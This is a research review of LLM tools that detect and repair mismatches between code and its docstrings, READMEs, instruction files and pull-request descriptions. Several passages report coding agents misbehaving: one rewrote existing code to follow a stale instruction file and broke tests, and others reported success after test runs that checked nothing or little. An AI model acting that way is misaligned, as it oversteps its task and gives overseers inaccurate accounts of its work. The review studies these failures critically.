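| Question in the form | Answer that signals a problem | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| "Is any core part of the documentation not implemented in the code?" | Yes | The report |
| "Does the code correctly implement what is mentioned in the documentation?" | No | The report |
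| "Is some code not documented or mentioned in the documentation?" | Yes | Nothing |

Xu and colleagues call step 3 local categorization. Each question appears right where the model writes its answer, so the model does not have to retain the category definitions while it reasons about the code. Step 4, external filtering, deletes the omissions. The third question is still useful because it gives the model a separate place to list omissions, so fewer end up among the contradictions.

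The researchers compared this design with simpler ones on the 52 Python functions:

| Method | Functions flagged | Flagged functions that were inconsistent | Omissions among reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 94% | 12% | 72% |
| Prompt defines omissions and forbids them | 98% | 12% | 28% |
| Model labels each problem, program deletes omissions | 39% | 10% | 50% |
| DocPrism | 14% | 71% | 0% |

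The third method also has an external filter, but the model labelled some omissions as contradictions, so the filter let them through. Local categorization accounts for the difference between that method and DocPrism.

The plain request found every inconsistent function, which is expected of a method that flags nearly everything. Xu and colleagues report a recall of 71% for DocPrism, but this doesn't fit their other scores. DocPrism flagged seven functions, five of them correctly, and had an accuracy of 94%, so it must have missed one of six inconsistent functions, which is a recall of 83%. With so few inconsistent functions, either figure is a rough guide at best.

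### DocPrism on four languages

The larger test, on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, gave the overall flag rate of 17% and precision of 63% mentioned earlier. An earlier version of the paper reported almost the same results, 15% and 62%, from 1,615 functions. By language, the latest figures are:

| Language | Functions | Flagged | Flagged functions that were inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
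| Python | 500 | 19% | 66% |
| TypeScript | 494 | 16% | 70% |
| C++ | 497 | 14% | 56% |
| Java | 500 | 18% | 58% |

Nearly half of the confirmed problems were conflicts between the described and actual behaviour, and another 30% were descriptions of features the code lacked. Most of the rest were smaller mismatches in names, types and parameters.

Among the mistaken reports, 48% came from faulty reasoning about the code or the text. In another 35%, the model lacked information about what another function did. For example, a docstring in the Python library Requests describes a function that prints "bug information". The function gets this information by calling `info()`, but DocPrism shows the model only one function at a time, so the model reported that the connection was unclear. `get_setting` has the same problem because the information needed to check it is in the store's file.

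DocPrism can also miss real problems. If the docstring of `get_setting` were just "Return the value of a setting", the missing warning about an error would count as an omission, and the filter would delete it. Xu and colleagues accept that some projects would want to know about such gaps. The filter would also delete a real contradiction if the model listed it only under the third question. This could happen because the model sometimes puts the same problem under two questions, and the second question is vaguely worded. In 3.7% of cases, the model did not fill in the form properly, and the program reported nothing.

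The filter was also necessary with a newer model, GPT-4.1. The prompt that forbids omissions still flagged 82% to 91% of functions, depending on the language, while DocPrism flagged 17% to 24%. The researchers did not check how many of the GPT-4.1 flags were correct, and the filter may matter less with the models of late 2026.

### Rewriting the comment

DocPrism leaves the correction to the developer. Rong and colleagues built C4RLLaMA, which also writes a new comment. They trained CodeLLaMA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 40,688 examples, each with a method and its comment before and after a revision. The model first checks whether the old comment fits the new code. If it doesn't, the model writes a replacement, and the training uses the developer's own revision as the correct answer. The training gives extra weight to the first step, because an error there leads to a needless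 rewrite or a missed one.

On test examples from the same collection, the judgement had a precision of 94% and a recall of 85% when the model saw only the current code. Human raters then examined a sample of 800 entries. According to the results section, they accepted 65.0% of the repairs when the model had seen only the current code and 55.9% when it had seen the change. (The two numbers are swapped in the abstract.) To be accepted, a repair only had to relate to the code and contain no explicit error. In some failed repairs, the model had corrected the spelling or rephrased the sentence but kept the false statement. Other failed repairs needed information from outside the code, such as a change in requirements.

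The detector did much worse on ordinary code. When Xu and colleagues ran it on their 500 Java functions, it flagged all of them. In a sample they checked by hand, only 8% of its flags led it to edit a part of the comment that was wrong. They blame the training data, in which every inconsistent example pairs an old comment with newer code, a combination that never existed in the real project. On these functions, a tool that rewrote every flagged comment would mostly replace good ones.

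A harder problem is that C4RLLaMA always changes the comment, even if the code is at fault. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) describes a bug that shows the harm this could do. According to its comment, a Java method empties a queue and notifies nearby devices of the change. The code emptied the queue but lacked the line that sends the notification. A tool that changes comments to match the code would have deleted the mention of the notification, which was the only sign in that method that something was missing. So a repair tool should show the conflict and let a developer decide whether to change the comment or the code.

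### What false comments do to people

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that gives some programmers false comments and counts their mistakes, but such experiments seem to be rare. In *Commenting source code*, Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues (2018) had 277 participants, mainly professional developers, do small programming tasks on code with different kinds of comments. They wanted to know whether comments are worth writing, which earlier studies had left uncertain, but they did not test wrong comments. In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, developers found documentation that the paper's tool had checked against the code more useful than the human-written original. However, this measures developers' opinions of usefulness, and the checked documentation was also meant to be more complete.

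The argument that comments contradicting the code harm human readers therefore depends mainly on Oxenhorn and colleagues' finding that many developers read the comment first and expect not to need the code.

### What false comments do to models

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs, with and without planted comments that contradicted the code. The comments lowered the share of correct answers by 13.5 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely between models. On one set of problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 66% to 32%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 74% to 67%. False messages in print statements lowered accuracy about as much as false comments, which suggests that the models relied on English text wherever it appeared. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The models date from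 2024 and early 2025, and the planted comments were more blatantly wrong than most real ones.

False comments can also hinder bug fixing. Vitale and colleagues trained two small models to repair Java methods, using comments that GPT-3.5 had written from the corrected code. The comments raised the share of exact repairs from 5.1% to 12.8% for one model and from 2.8% to 9.8% for the other. This is a best case because the comments describe the code the model has to produce. When GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the buggy code instead, the results were the same as without comments or slightly worse. Larger models may be less affected. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), comments based on buggy code tended to mislead the smaller models, but the larger Codex still wrote fewer bugs with them than without comments.

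*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when models write new code. The researchers gave weaker models comments from stronger models' solutions. Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the weaker models' success rate by 17.2% on average. Comments from failed solutions brought no reliable gain, and comments written for a different problem lowered the rate by 20.8%.

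As noted earlier, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* found a link between docstrings that repeat a bug and misguided tests, which fits this pattern. Some of that link may come from the buggy code itself, because a bug that is hard to notice when writing the docstring is probably also hard to notice when writing the tests.

True comments do not always compensate for this risk. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions made no difference to an agent's success when they merely restated readable code. They helped when they supplied something the code did not show, such as a rule that callers must follow. Such statements are also the hardest to check against the code.

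### Current agents and out-of-date instructions

The clearest experiments with current models concern instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which describe how a project works for coding agents. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` where the code used a logging system. Two agents then added a feature to each project and followed the file in 90.1% of the choices.

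Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code in a conflict and report the conflict, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Xu and Wu argue that agents follow the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to treat as less authoritative. A docstring arrives with the code, so it may have less influence than an instruction file. The added sentence would be the wrong rule for a project where the file is right and the code is out of date.

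Out-of-date instructions can also waste work without damaging the result. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 22 bug-fixing tasks with three real instructions that had become false, each left as it was, corrected or removed. One was a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the system reported success because the agents had passed the output through another program that shortens text. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with this command, its first check of the fix tested nothing.

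The agents nearly always noticed, found the right folder and fixed the bug. Sonnet took about two more steps per run with the false command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no increase for the other two instructions. But none of the agents corrected the file, so the next agent to need the command would start with the same mistake.

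## READMEs: writing them and keeping them true

A README is harder to check than a docstring because it describes a whole project and often things outside it. An installation command may depend on a configuration file, a package that another team publishes, and a web address that can stop working even if the project doesn't change. There is no single piece of code to compare a README with, so a model that writes or checks one first has to find the facts behind each sentence.

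### From a list of files to a finished README

For their June 2026 comparison, Saleh and colleagues collected 180 GitHub repositories created after August 2025, to reduce the chance that the writing model, GPT-5.1, had seen them in training. They removed the README and all other files in Markdown, the text format of most READMEs, so the model had to write a README from code and configuration files. The system described earlier selects files by file and folder names alone, then indexes them and retrieves passages for the writing model. It can therefore leave out an important file with an uninformative name.

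In the single-agent version, the model writes the whole README in one go. The multi-agent version divides the work:

1. One agent writes a profile of the project, with its type, dependencies, commands and main features.
2. A planner turns the profile into an ordered list of sections, with instructions for each.
3. Two writers retrieve passages for each section and draft it. One handles technical sections such as installation, and the other handles administrative ones such as the licence.
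4. A reviewer searches the index for the code behind each draft, and returns inaccurate or incomplete sections to the writers.
5. Another agent joins the sections and removes repeated commands.

In a third version, a person writes the plan in step 2 and the other steps stay the same.

Step 4 is the only step that checks whether the text is true. If a section fails this review three times in a row, the system accepts the last attempt, because otherwise it might never finish. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that this can let poor text through. A section that failed three times is probably the one that most needs a human check, but step 5 merges it with the rest.

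The extra agents made little difference to how closely the text resembled the original README:

| Version | Repositories | ROUGE-L (0 to 1) | Tokens per README | Seconds per README |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 180 | 0.201 | 7,840 | 40 |
| Multi-agent | 180 | 0.196 | 56,242 | 78 |
| Multi-agent, human plan | 20 | 0.232 | 79,196 | 148 |

LARCH, the older tool that works from a single file, scored 0.102. Word overlap is weak evidence that a text is true (see the section on docstrings), and it is even weaker for READMEs, because two good READMEs for the same project can share few words.

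For 20 of the repositories, the researchers also checked by hand which of 12 commonly recommended sections each README contained, and an LLM judge scored the READMEs out of 10:

| README | Judge's average | Scored 5 or lower | Recommended sections present | Sections that are on the recommended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent, human plan | 8.60 | 1.25% | 75% | 86% |
| Multi-agent | 7.55 | 2.5% | 70% | 98% |
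| Original, by developers | 7.36 | 17.5% | 67% | 72% |
| Single agent | 7.25 | 6.25% | 49% | 78% |

The versions with a human plan scored well above the originals, but they aren't necessarily better READMEs. The judge scored completeness and fit with the same list of 12 sections. According to Saleh and colleagues, the originals lost points mainly because they had project-specific sections and left out setup instructions or prerequisites. Missing setup instructions are a fault, but a project-specific section could be the most useful part of a README. Neither the judge's criteria nor the manual count included running the installation command.

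The advantage of the human plans suggests that models are weak at deciding what a README should contain. But the human plans were also more detailed, so the version that used them retrieved, wrote and reviewed more sections.

### Testing documentation with questions

*Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether documentation is useful to someone working on the software. Its benchmark, SWD-Bench, gives a model passages from a project's documentation and asks it questions about the project, so a false or missing statement can lead to a wrong answer. The benchmark covers all of a repository's documentation, including docstrings.

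The questions come from pull requests in 12 well-known Python projects. The researchers started with about 177,000 pull requests and kept 4,170 that added features. Claude Sonnet 4 described each feature without naming the files involved. The answering model has to decide whether the feature exists in the current version, name the files that implement it, and fill in technical details blanked out of the description. The correct answers come from the pull request.

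To save money, Wang and colleagues used 480 of the 4,170 entries. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 4,096 tokens of documentation per question:

| Documentation | Does the feature exist? (guessing gives 50%) | Files named (F1) | Blanks filled exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepWiki | 56% | 57% | 26% |
| AutoDoc | 61% | 65% | 27% |
| Model that sees one function or class at a time | 61% | 63% | 28% |
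| Developers' own | 63% | 68% | 28% |
| DocAgent | 63% | 66% | 28% |
| RepoAgent | 70% | 71% | 30% |

RepoAgent, which maps the dependencies of the whole repository before it writes, produced better documentation than the developers' own, but this raised the share of filled blanks only from 20% to 30%. Even the best generated documentation was no substitute for the source code. When the model could also retrieve code, its score for whether a feature exists rose from 70% to 76%, and its score for naming files rose from 71% to 80%.

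A fill-in-the-blank test can distinguish between descriptions that an LLM judge rates equally. In one example, the judge gave 5 out of 5 to each of two generated descriptions of a feature in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The answering model filled all four blanks with RepoAgent's description, but none with the description from a model that had seen only one piece of code at a time.

Wang and colleagues also gave documentation to SWE-agent, a coding agent, while it worked on 57 reported issues. They report that RepoAgent's documentation raised the agent's success rate by 20%. The agent solved 30 issues instead of 25, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the documentation helped.

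SWD-Bench's questions cover what a contributor needs to know. A newcomer reading a README is more likely to ask how to install the software and whether the links work, and a program can answer some of these questions without a language model. In *Linting Style and Substance in READMEs*, Mynampaty, Josephine and colleagues (2026) built LintMe, which checks a README against a list of separate rules. Some rules are ordinary programs, such as one that looks for broken links, and others use a language model, for example to judge whether the text contains jargon.

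On five READMEs, LintMe flagged about 25 issues on average. Four language models flagged about 10 when given only the README and about 7 when also given LintMe's list of rules. Mynampaty and colleagues matched the models' remarks to LintMe's own rules and did not measure how many flagged issues were real, so a higher count could include more false alarms. Because an address either loads or does not, this is less of a concern for the rules that test links.

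### What an out-of-date README can cost

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, describe a case from youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. Its README gave `youtube-dl -U` as the update command. In February 2023, YouTube changed some of the data it sends, and the program began to fail with the message "Unable to extract uploader id". The developers fixed the problem in the main version of the code the next day but published no new stable release. The latest stable release dated from December 2021, so users who ran the update command were told they were already up to date.

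Maintainers gave working instructions in a discussion on the project's issue tracker, telling users to install the program from the main version. Many users evidently did not find these instructions. Over the next three and a half months, people opened 670 issues, 518 of them (77%) about this failure, which the developers had already fixed. Maintainers had to redirect users and warn that they might delete duplicate comments. The head of Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software, asked for any new release that would stop the reports. None came, and Homebrew deprecated youtube-dl in November 2023 and removed it two years later.

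Gao and colleagues caution that Homebrew's decision reflected wider concerns about maintenance, so the README alone does not explain it. Nor does the README alone explain the 518 issues. The underlying problem was the lack of a release, and some of these users would probably have reported the failure without opening the README. The case shows that a lot of work can follow when published instructions no longer lead to an existing fix, but it is unclear how much of that work a corrected README would have saved.

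The researchers also suggest that a documentation check on the pull request with the fix could have caught the mismatch. But changing how the program reads YouTube's data did not itself make the update command false. The command failed users because no release followed the fix, and a checker would have had to look at the project's release history as well as the diff to know that this was likely.

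### Deciding whether a pull request makes the README false

Gao and colleagues built a tool for the more typical case, in which a code change makes part of the README out of date. The tool takes a pull request and the current README, predicts whether the README needs an update and, if so, lists up to five paragraphs to update, with a reason for each. A person then writes the changes. For example, JabRef, a reference manager, renamed its browser add-on from "JabFox" to "JabRef Browser Extension". The tool identified the line in the README that still had the old name.

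In early trials, a model given all the information and the whole task at once wrongly flagged more than 60% of the pull requests that needed no README update. The researchers therefore split the task into three prompts. In the first, the model compares the README with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and list of changed files, and discards most pull requests. (A commit is one recorded set of changes, and a pull request can contain several.) In the second, the model decides whether this information is enough to find the affected paragraphs. If it isn't, a program fetches the changes to the most relevant files. In the third, the model picks the paragraphs and gives its reasons.

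A final review then rejects suggestions that are vague, refer to things that don't exist, or would add more detail than the README normally gives. In the better version, this review can also make the tool try again with more files if a reason is too general, or with fewer if the reason refers to something invented.

The test used 25,511 pull requests from 714 popular repositories. Developers had changed the README along with the code in 10,702 of them, and had not in the other 14,809. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, had the best results. It flagged 50% of the pull requests with a README change and ignored 98.7% of those without one.

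On this test set, 97% of its flags were correct. That figure is misleading, because 42% of the test cases had a README change, while in the full collection of 4.4 million pull requests only 0.8% did. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated what developers would see if 1% of pull requests needed an update, and arrived at 28%. The following counts are an illustration that matches their result:

| | README needs an update | README needs no update | Total |
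|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 50 | 129 | 179 |
| Tool ignores it | 50 | 9,771 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 179 flags, 50 (about 28%) are correct. The tool wrongly flags only 1.3% of the pull requests that need no update, but there are 99 times as many of these as pull requests that need one, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones.

Small changes in the error rate therefore matter a great deal. With a single prompt, the same model caught 77% of the README changes but flagged 30% of the other pull requests. In the illustration, it would raise about 3,000 flags to find 77 real cases, so only about one flag in 40 would be right. Removing the final review would have a similar but smaller effect. The tool would find 70 of the 100 cases instead of 50, but the share of correct flags would fall from 28% to 15%.

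The assumed 1% is slightly high. At the observed 0.8%, about 24% of flags would be correct. Even the 0.8% includes pull requests that the researchers left out of the test, such as those with "README" in the title.

### Updates that developers had missed

All these figures treat what the developers did as the correct answer. A flag counts as right if the developers changed the README in the same pull request, and as wrong if they did not. But developers sometimes forget to update the README, and they also make changes to it that no tool could predict from the code. Gao and colleagues examined 200 cases in which models had missed a changed paragraph. The most common group of causes included cosmetic edits, corrections of older mistakes, and changes unrelated to the purpose of the pull request.

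To look for forgotten updates, the researchers ran the tool on the full history of 20 repositories, about 168,000 pull requests. It flagged 1,832 that had left the README unchanged. In 425 of these cases, someone edited the section the tool had named within a month. The researchers examined 163 of the 425:

- In 25 cases, the later edit made the update that the tool had recommended.
- In 10 cases, the update was needed and the README was still out of date.
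- In the other 128, the later edit had nothing to do with the pull request.

The first two groups make up 21.5% of the sample. Gao and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because some projects deliberately leave documentation until a release, so a later edit does not prove that anyone forgot. The ten remaining cases give a cautious estimate of 6.1%. Neither percentage applies to all 1,832 flags, since the sample included only cases with a later edit to the same section. Still, the finding means that some of the 129 "wrong" flags in the illustration would be useful.

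A JabRef maintainer reviewed eight recommendations and considered six valid, including two with no later edit. This evidence is anecdotal because the researchers chose the cases and had already confirmed half of them. The maintainer said that checking one of the unnecessary recommendations took 20 seconds, and that they would expect "two-thirds to three-quarters to be OK". The tool's 28% is well below that, but the maintainer was willing to accept bad suggestions if the tool caught a frequent mistake. Gao and colleagues say that the tool is not reliable enough to keep a README up to date, and present it as a way to direct attention.

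Catching a missed documentation update early may matter. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that after a coding agent changed a file without documenting the change, later changes to that file were much less likely to come with documentation.

### How READU looks for contradictions

Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, take a different approach. Instead of predicting whether developers would edit the README, their tool looks for a specific fact that contradicts it. It also covers more than the main README, because large projects have many guides, tutorials and installation pages. The Linux kernel has hundreds of such files. READU runs on each commit in five steps:

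1. A filter discards commits that are unlikely to make any documentation false. It keeps every commit that edits a documentation file. For the rest, a model reads the diff and keeps the commit if there is a plausible risk.
2. An agent looks for contradictions inside the repository. It starts from the changed files, searches the documentation for related terms, and compares the passages it finds with the new code.
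3. A second agent, working in parallel, compares the documentation with facts outside the repository. It can open web addresses, look up packages in public registries and download published software.
4. A model acting as alert judge reviews the findings. It rejects speculation and problems that existed before the commit, and merges duplicates.
5. A repair agent edits the documentation and produces a patch, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept.

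An example from Linux shows why the second step needs an agent. A commit renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but a guide in another folder still used the old name. The guide also correctly used `mmap()` as the name of a general operation. A simple search and replace would have changed both, but READU changed only the outdated field name.

The third step found an omission in the documentation of Spring Boot, a Java framework. The documentation listed the login providers that needed little configuration but left out X, the social network. The list of supported providers is in Spring Security, a separate project that Spring Boot depends on, so the agent had to look up the right version of that project. Maintainers accepted READU's patches for both problems.

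### What READU found

Baek and colleagues ran READU with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, on the 1,000 most recent commits from each of six popular projects: Ollama, React, AutoGPT, Spring Boot, TensorFlow and Linux. READU raised 325 alerts, of which the researchers judged 244 true and 81 false, a precision of 75%. Each commit took 47 seconds and cost less than one US cent on average, mainly because the filter discarded 4,196 of the 6,000 commits.

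The true alerts cover several kinds of problem:

| Problem | True alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text differs from the code | 81 | A README says that a program uses 30 steps to make an image, but the default is 9 |
| Wrong reference to something outside the project | 63 | An installation command downloads a script from an address that does not exist |
| Missing feature or parameter | 48 | A page lists two fields of a message but leaves out a third |
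| Instructions that do not work | 27 | A build command lacks an option that the code requires |
| Documents or names that disagree | 24 | The Italian page for Linux asks for an older version of Rust than the English one |
| Typing error | 1 | |

The 48 missing features are omissions, a category that DocPrism, the docstring checker described earlier, deletes from its reports. For READU, omissions were mostly worth reporting, perhaps because a commit that adds a feature gives a clear reason to mention it. Still, 14 of the 81 false alerts were about gaps in documents that were never meant to be complete, such as examples and partial lists.

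The largest group of false alerts, 32, described plausible problems that existed before the commit. Baek and colleagues count them as false because READU is supposed to report only what a commit has broken, but a maintainer might still want to know about them. Misreading the code or the scope of the change caused 18 more, harmless differences in wording or syntax caused 12, and wrong or incomplete outside evidence caused 5.

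Without the alert judge, READU produced 275 true alerts and 180 false ones, and its precision fell to 60%. Nearly all the false alerts that the judge removed were about problems older than the commit, which fell from 125 to 32. Other false alerts fell only from 55 to 49. So the judge was good at recognising when a commit had not caused a problem, but it did little to filter out alerts based on misread code. It also removed 31 true alerts, although some may have been duplicates.

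The repair agent produced correct patches for 217 of the 244 true alerts. Of the other 27, the researchers judged 16 to be wrong and could not decide about 11. Typical faults were a missing detail, a change to the wrong value and, in two cases, the removal of useful text. A maintainer who received all 325 alerts would get a correct patch for about two-thirds of them.

The repair agent generally treats the code as right and the documentation as wrong. This assumption is safer here than in the comment-repair tools discussed earlier, because someone has usually just changed the code on purpose. A maintainer still has to check the assumption.

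### The comparison with Codex Review and other tools

Baek and colleagues ran five other methods on the same commits:

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| READU | 244 | 81 | 75% |
| Codex Review, a general code reviewer from OpenAI | 64 | 38 | 63% |
| Mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent | 63 | 45 | 58% |
| One request to the model | 29 | 18 | 62% |
| The README tool by Gao and colleagues | 7 | 29 | 19% |
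| DOCER, which searches for deleted names | 0 | 3 | 0% |

All the methods that use a language model ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the result for Codex Review reflects its design with a cheap model and is weak evidence of how it performs with OpenAI's best models. Codex Review also reviewed the whole change, as it usually does, while READU looks only for documentation errors. Codex Review raised 44 true alerts that the other two agent-based tools did not, and 23 of them concerned typos, grammar or formatting.

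The comparison with the tool by Gao and colleagues is uneven too, because that tool reads only the README in a project's top folder, while 228 of READU's true alerts concern other files. In the top-level READMEs, READU found 16 problems and the older tool found 7. The older tool's 19% precision is based on a different standard of correctness, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 28% calculated earlier.

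Of the two agents that check for contradictions, the one that looks inside the repository contributed more. Removing it cut the true alerts from 244 to 74, while removing the one that looks outside cut them to 204 and raised precision to 80%. Precision also varied between projects, from 82% for AutoGPT to 21% for React, where READU often flagged simplified explanations as errors.

The researchers reported 66 problems to the projects, some of them from an earlier run. Maintainers confirmed 44 and had fixed 26 by the time of the paper:

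| Project | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 22 | 22 | 4 |
| Spring Boot | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| TensorFlow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoGPT | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ollama | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| React | 4 | 0 | 0 |

AutoGPT, Ollama and React had not responded, so the unconfirmed reports are unanswered rather than rejected. But Ollama and AutoGPT account for 195 of the 244 true alerts, and the only evidence that those 195 are right is the researchers' own labels. Two of the researchers labelled a shared sample and agreed on 92% of the alerts in the final round.

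### How much the checkers miss

Baek and colleagues did not measure recall, but their comparison gives an upper limit for READU's. Codex Review and Mini-SWE-agent each raised true alerts that the other two agent-based tools missed, 78 in total. READU therefore found at most 244 of 322 known problems, or 76%, and its real recall could be much lower. Each method was run only once, so the counts might change on another run.

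*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, October 2026), a small study, measured the recall of a monthly documentation audit in which an agent compares a repository's documents with its files and history. The answer key contained 47 real out-of-date statements that the author had later corrected. A single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only half of them on average, although at least 93% of its findings were correct. The true recall may be lower, because an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47, so the key over-represents errors that models can find. The repository was also the author's personal collection of notes and scripts, so the result may not carry over to a large software project.

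Hassanzadeh Aliabadi got better results from a narrow mechanical check. His documents stated how many workflow files the repository contained, and agents often failed to update the number when they added one. No wrong count was committed when a program counted the files before each commit, but the mistake came back in a replay without the check. Such checks catch only the error they target, and in his repository a different kind of out-of-date statement appeared within one to nine days of each new check.

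Some errors also don't show up in a diff, as in the youtube-dl case, where the missing instructions were in the issue tracker. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that uses support requests to find such gaps. An agent drafts an answer to each request from the documentation alone. If the engineer on duty gives a different answer, a second agent identifies and records what the documentation lacks. A third drafts the missing text, and a person reviews it before it is added.

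In one case, a user asked why a long-running analysis had disappeared. The agent suggested that a newer job had replaced it or that the default view was hiding it. The engineer knew that a maintenance update had restarted the machine and that restarted jobs have a time limit, which the documentation did not mention.

Over 43 days, the system handled 499 requests and found 92 gaps. It also had an agent that, like READU, checked for code changes that could make the documentation false, but it recorded no gaps in this period. This agent depends on a list that links each piece of code to the documents about it, so it can't detect a document missing from the list.

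To test the repairs, Masoero had the agent answer 35 of the requests again with the updated documentation. LLM judges that were not told which answer was which preferred the new one in 25 cases. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the new text was written to fill the gaps those same requests had revealed. A harder test would use new requests. The system's records mark all 92 gaps as fixed, most of them in one batch at the end of the period, but only 7 have a labelled change in the documentation's history.

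## Pull-request descriptions that do not match the change

A pull-request description helps reviewers decide whether to accept a change. After the merge, it stays in the project's history, where developers look for the reasons behind the code.

### What belongs in a description

Reviewers need to know what changed, why, how the author tested it, and what the author left undone. For the invented `get_setting` change, a good description might cover these points:

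| Reviewers' question | Possible answer | Does the diff show it? |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Settings now come from the shared store, and unknown names raise an error | Partly, because the error is in the store's file, which did not change |
| Why? | Two programs were using different values for the same setting | No |
| How did the author test it? | Ran all the tests and looked up one missing name by hand | Only whether test files changed |
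| What is still to do? | Some callers still expect `None` | No |

A model that sees only the diff has to guess most of this or leave it out.

People also often leave recommended information out of pull-request descriptions. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) found eight recommended elements in 22 guides: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, links to related issues, a description of the tests, the kind of feedback wanted, the order to read the files in, and screenshots. They then looked for most of these in about 80,000 pull requests from 2019 or earlier, before language models wrote such text. About 55% gave a purpose and 55% explained the code, but only 14% mentioned tests.

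The researchers could not count how many descriptions gave a reason for the change. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label the elements of each description and checked 100 descriptions by hand. The model's precision averaged 85% across the elements but was 30% for the reason, so most of the descriptions it labelled as giving a reason did not give one. A newer model might do better, but the result suggests that reasons are hard to recognise automatically, even in a finished description.

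### Summarizing a finished diff

In March 2023, a limited group of projects began trying GitHub's Copilot for Pull Requests, an early tool for writing descriptions. A developer typed a marker such as `copilot:summary` in the description, and GPT-4 replaced it with text about the change. Other markers produced a list of edits with links to the code, or a poem.

In *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024) compared 18,256 pull requests that used an AI tool for writing descriptions with 54,188 from the same projects that did not. After adjusting for differences such as the size of the change and the author's experience, they found that reviews with the tool took 19.3 hours less on average and that the odds of a merge were 1.57 times as high. They credit the tool with both differences, but developers chose when to use it and may have used it more on changes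 that were nearly ready, and neither result measures whether the generated text was true.

The developers mostly added information to the generated text that a diff doesn't contain. The most common additions were template text and links to issues or other documents. They also added the purpose of the change in 77 cases and information about testing in 55.

Xiao and colleagues also identified 311 pull requests in which developers had edited the generated text. Some edits were a matter of taste, including 34 that removed the poem. Others corrected the content. One developer crossed out the whole summary and wrote "Nope, you didn't get it this time". Another changed the stated reason for deleting code from "unused methods" to "duplicate method definitions". A third removed a claim that a small change in log messages improved the performance of a lane-change planner.

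The 311 are under 2% of the closed pull requests that used the tool. This isn't an error rate, because the researchers left out cases where developers just reran the tool, and some developers probably left wrong text in place.

### When an agent describes its own work

A tool that summarizes a finished diff can misread the code or invent a purpose for the change, but it has no earlier plan to describe by mistake. A coding agent has the task and the output of its own commands, so it can explain why it made the change and how it tested it. But if it writes the description from its plan and then fails to complete a step, or later undoes one, the description will include changes that are not in the diff. Descriptions can also become outdated during review. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that AI-generated material lags behind as the code is revised.

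Statements about tests can mislead even when they are true. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines what coding agents do and report when they get a request wrong. Across ten models, 59% of failures came after a clean local test run. A separate sample included 184 failures in which the agent's last tests had passed and its closing message claimed success. The agent had run the project's full test suite in 93 of these, and its own script or a selection of tests in the rest.

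A pull-request description can truthfully state that all existing tests pass even if those tests never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none of the changed lines. For many of these pull requests, passing tests would tell the reviewer almost nothing about the change.

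Reviewers therefore need to see which tests ran and what they checked. *VeeReview* (2026) uses a tool to look for this evidence in agents' pull requests. In 71.6% of cases where a pull request stated a requirement, the tool found no evidence that anyone had checked whether the change met it. Human raters agreed only weakly on this category, so the percentage is uncertain. The paper advises opening the test results that a description cites to see whether they concern the changed behaviour.

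### Mismatches in 23,247 pull requests

The largest count of descriptions that don't fit their diffs comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They started with 33,596 pull requests by five agents in popular GitHub projects. They kept the closed ones that had a permissive licence and belonged to one of the six most common types of task, which left 23,247. A program then gave each a score from 0 to 1 for how well the title and description fit the change:

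```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope part measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the diff contains the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the task's label, such as "bug fix".

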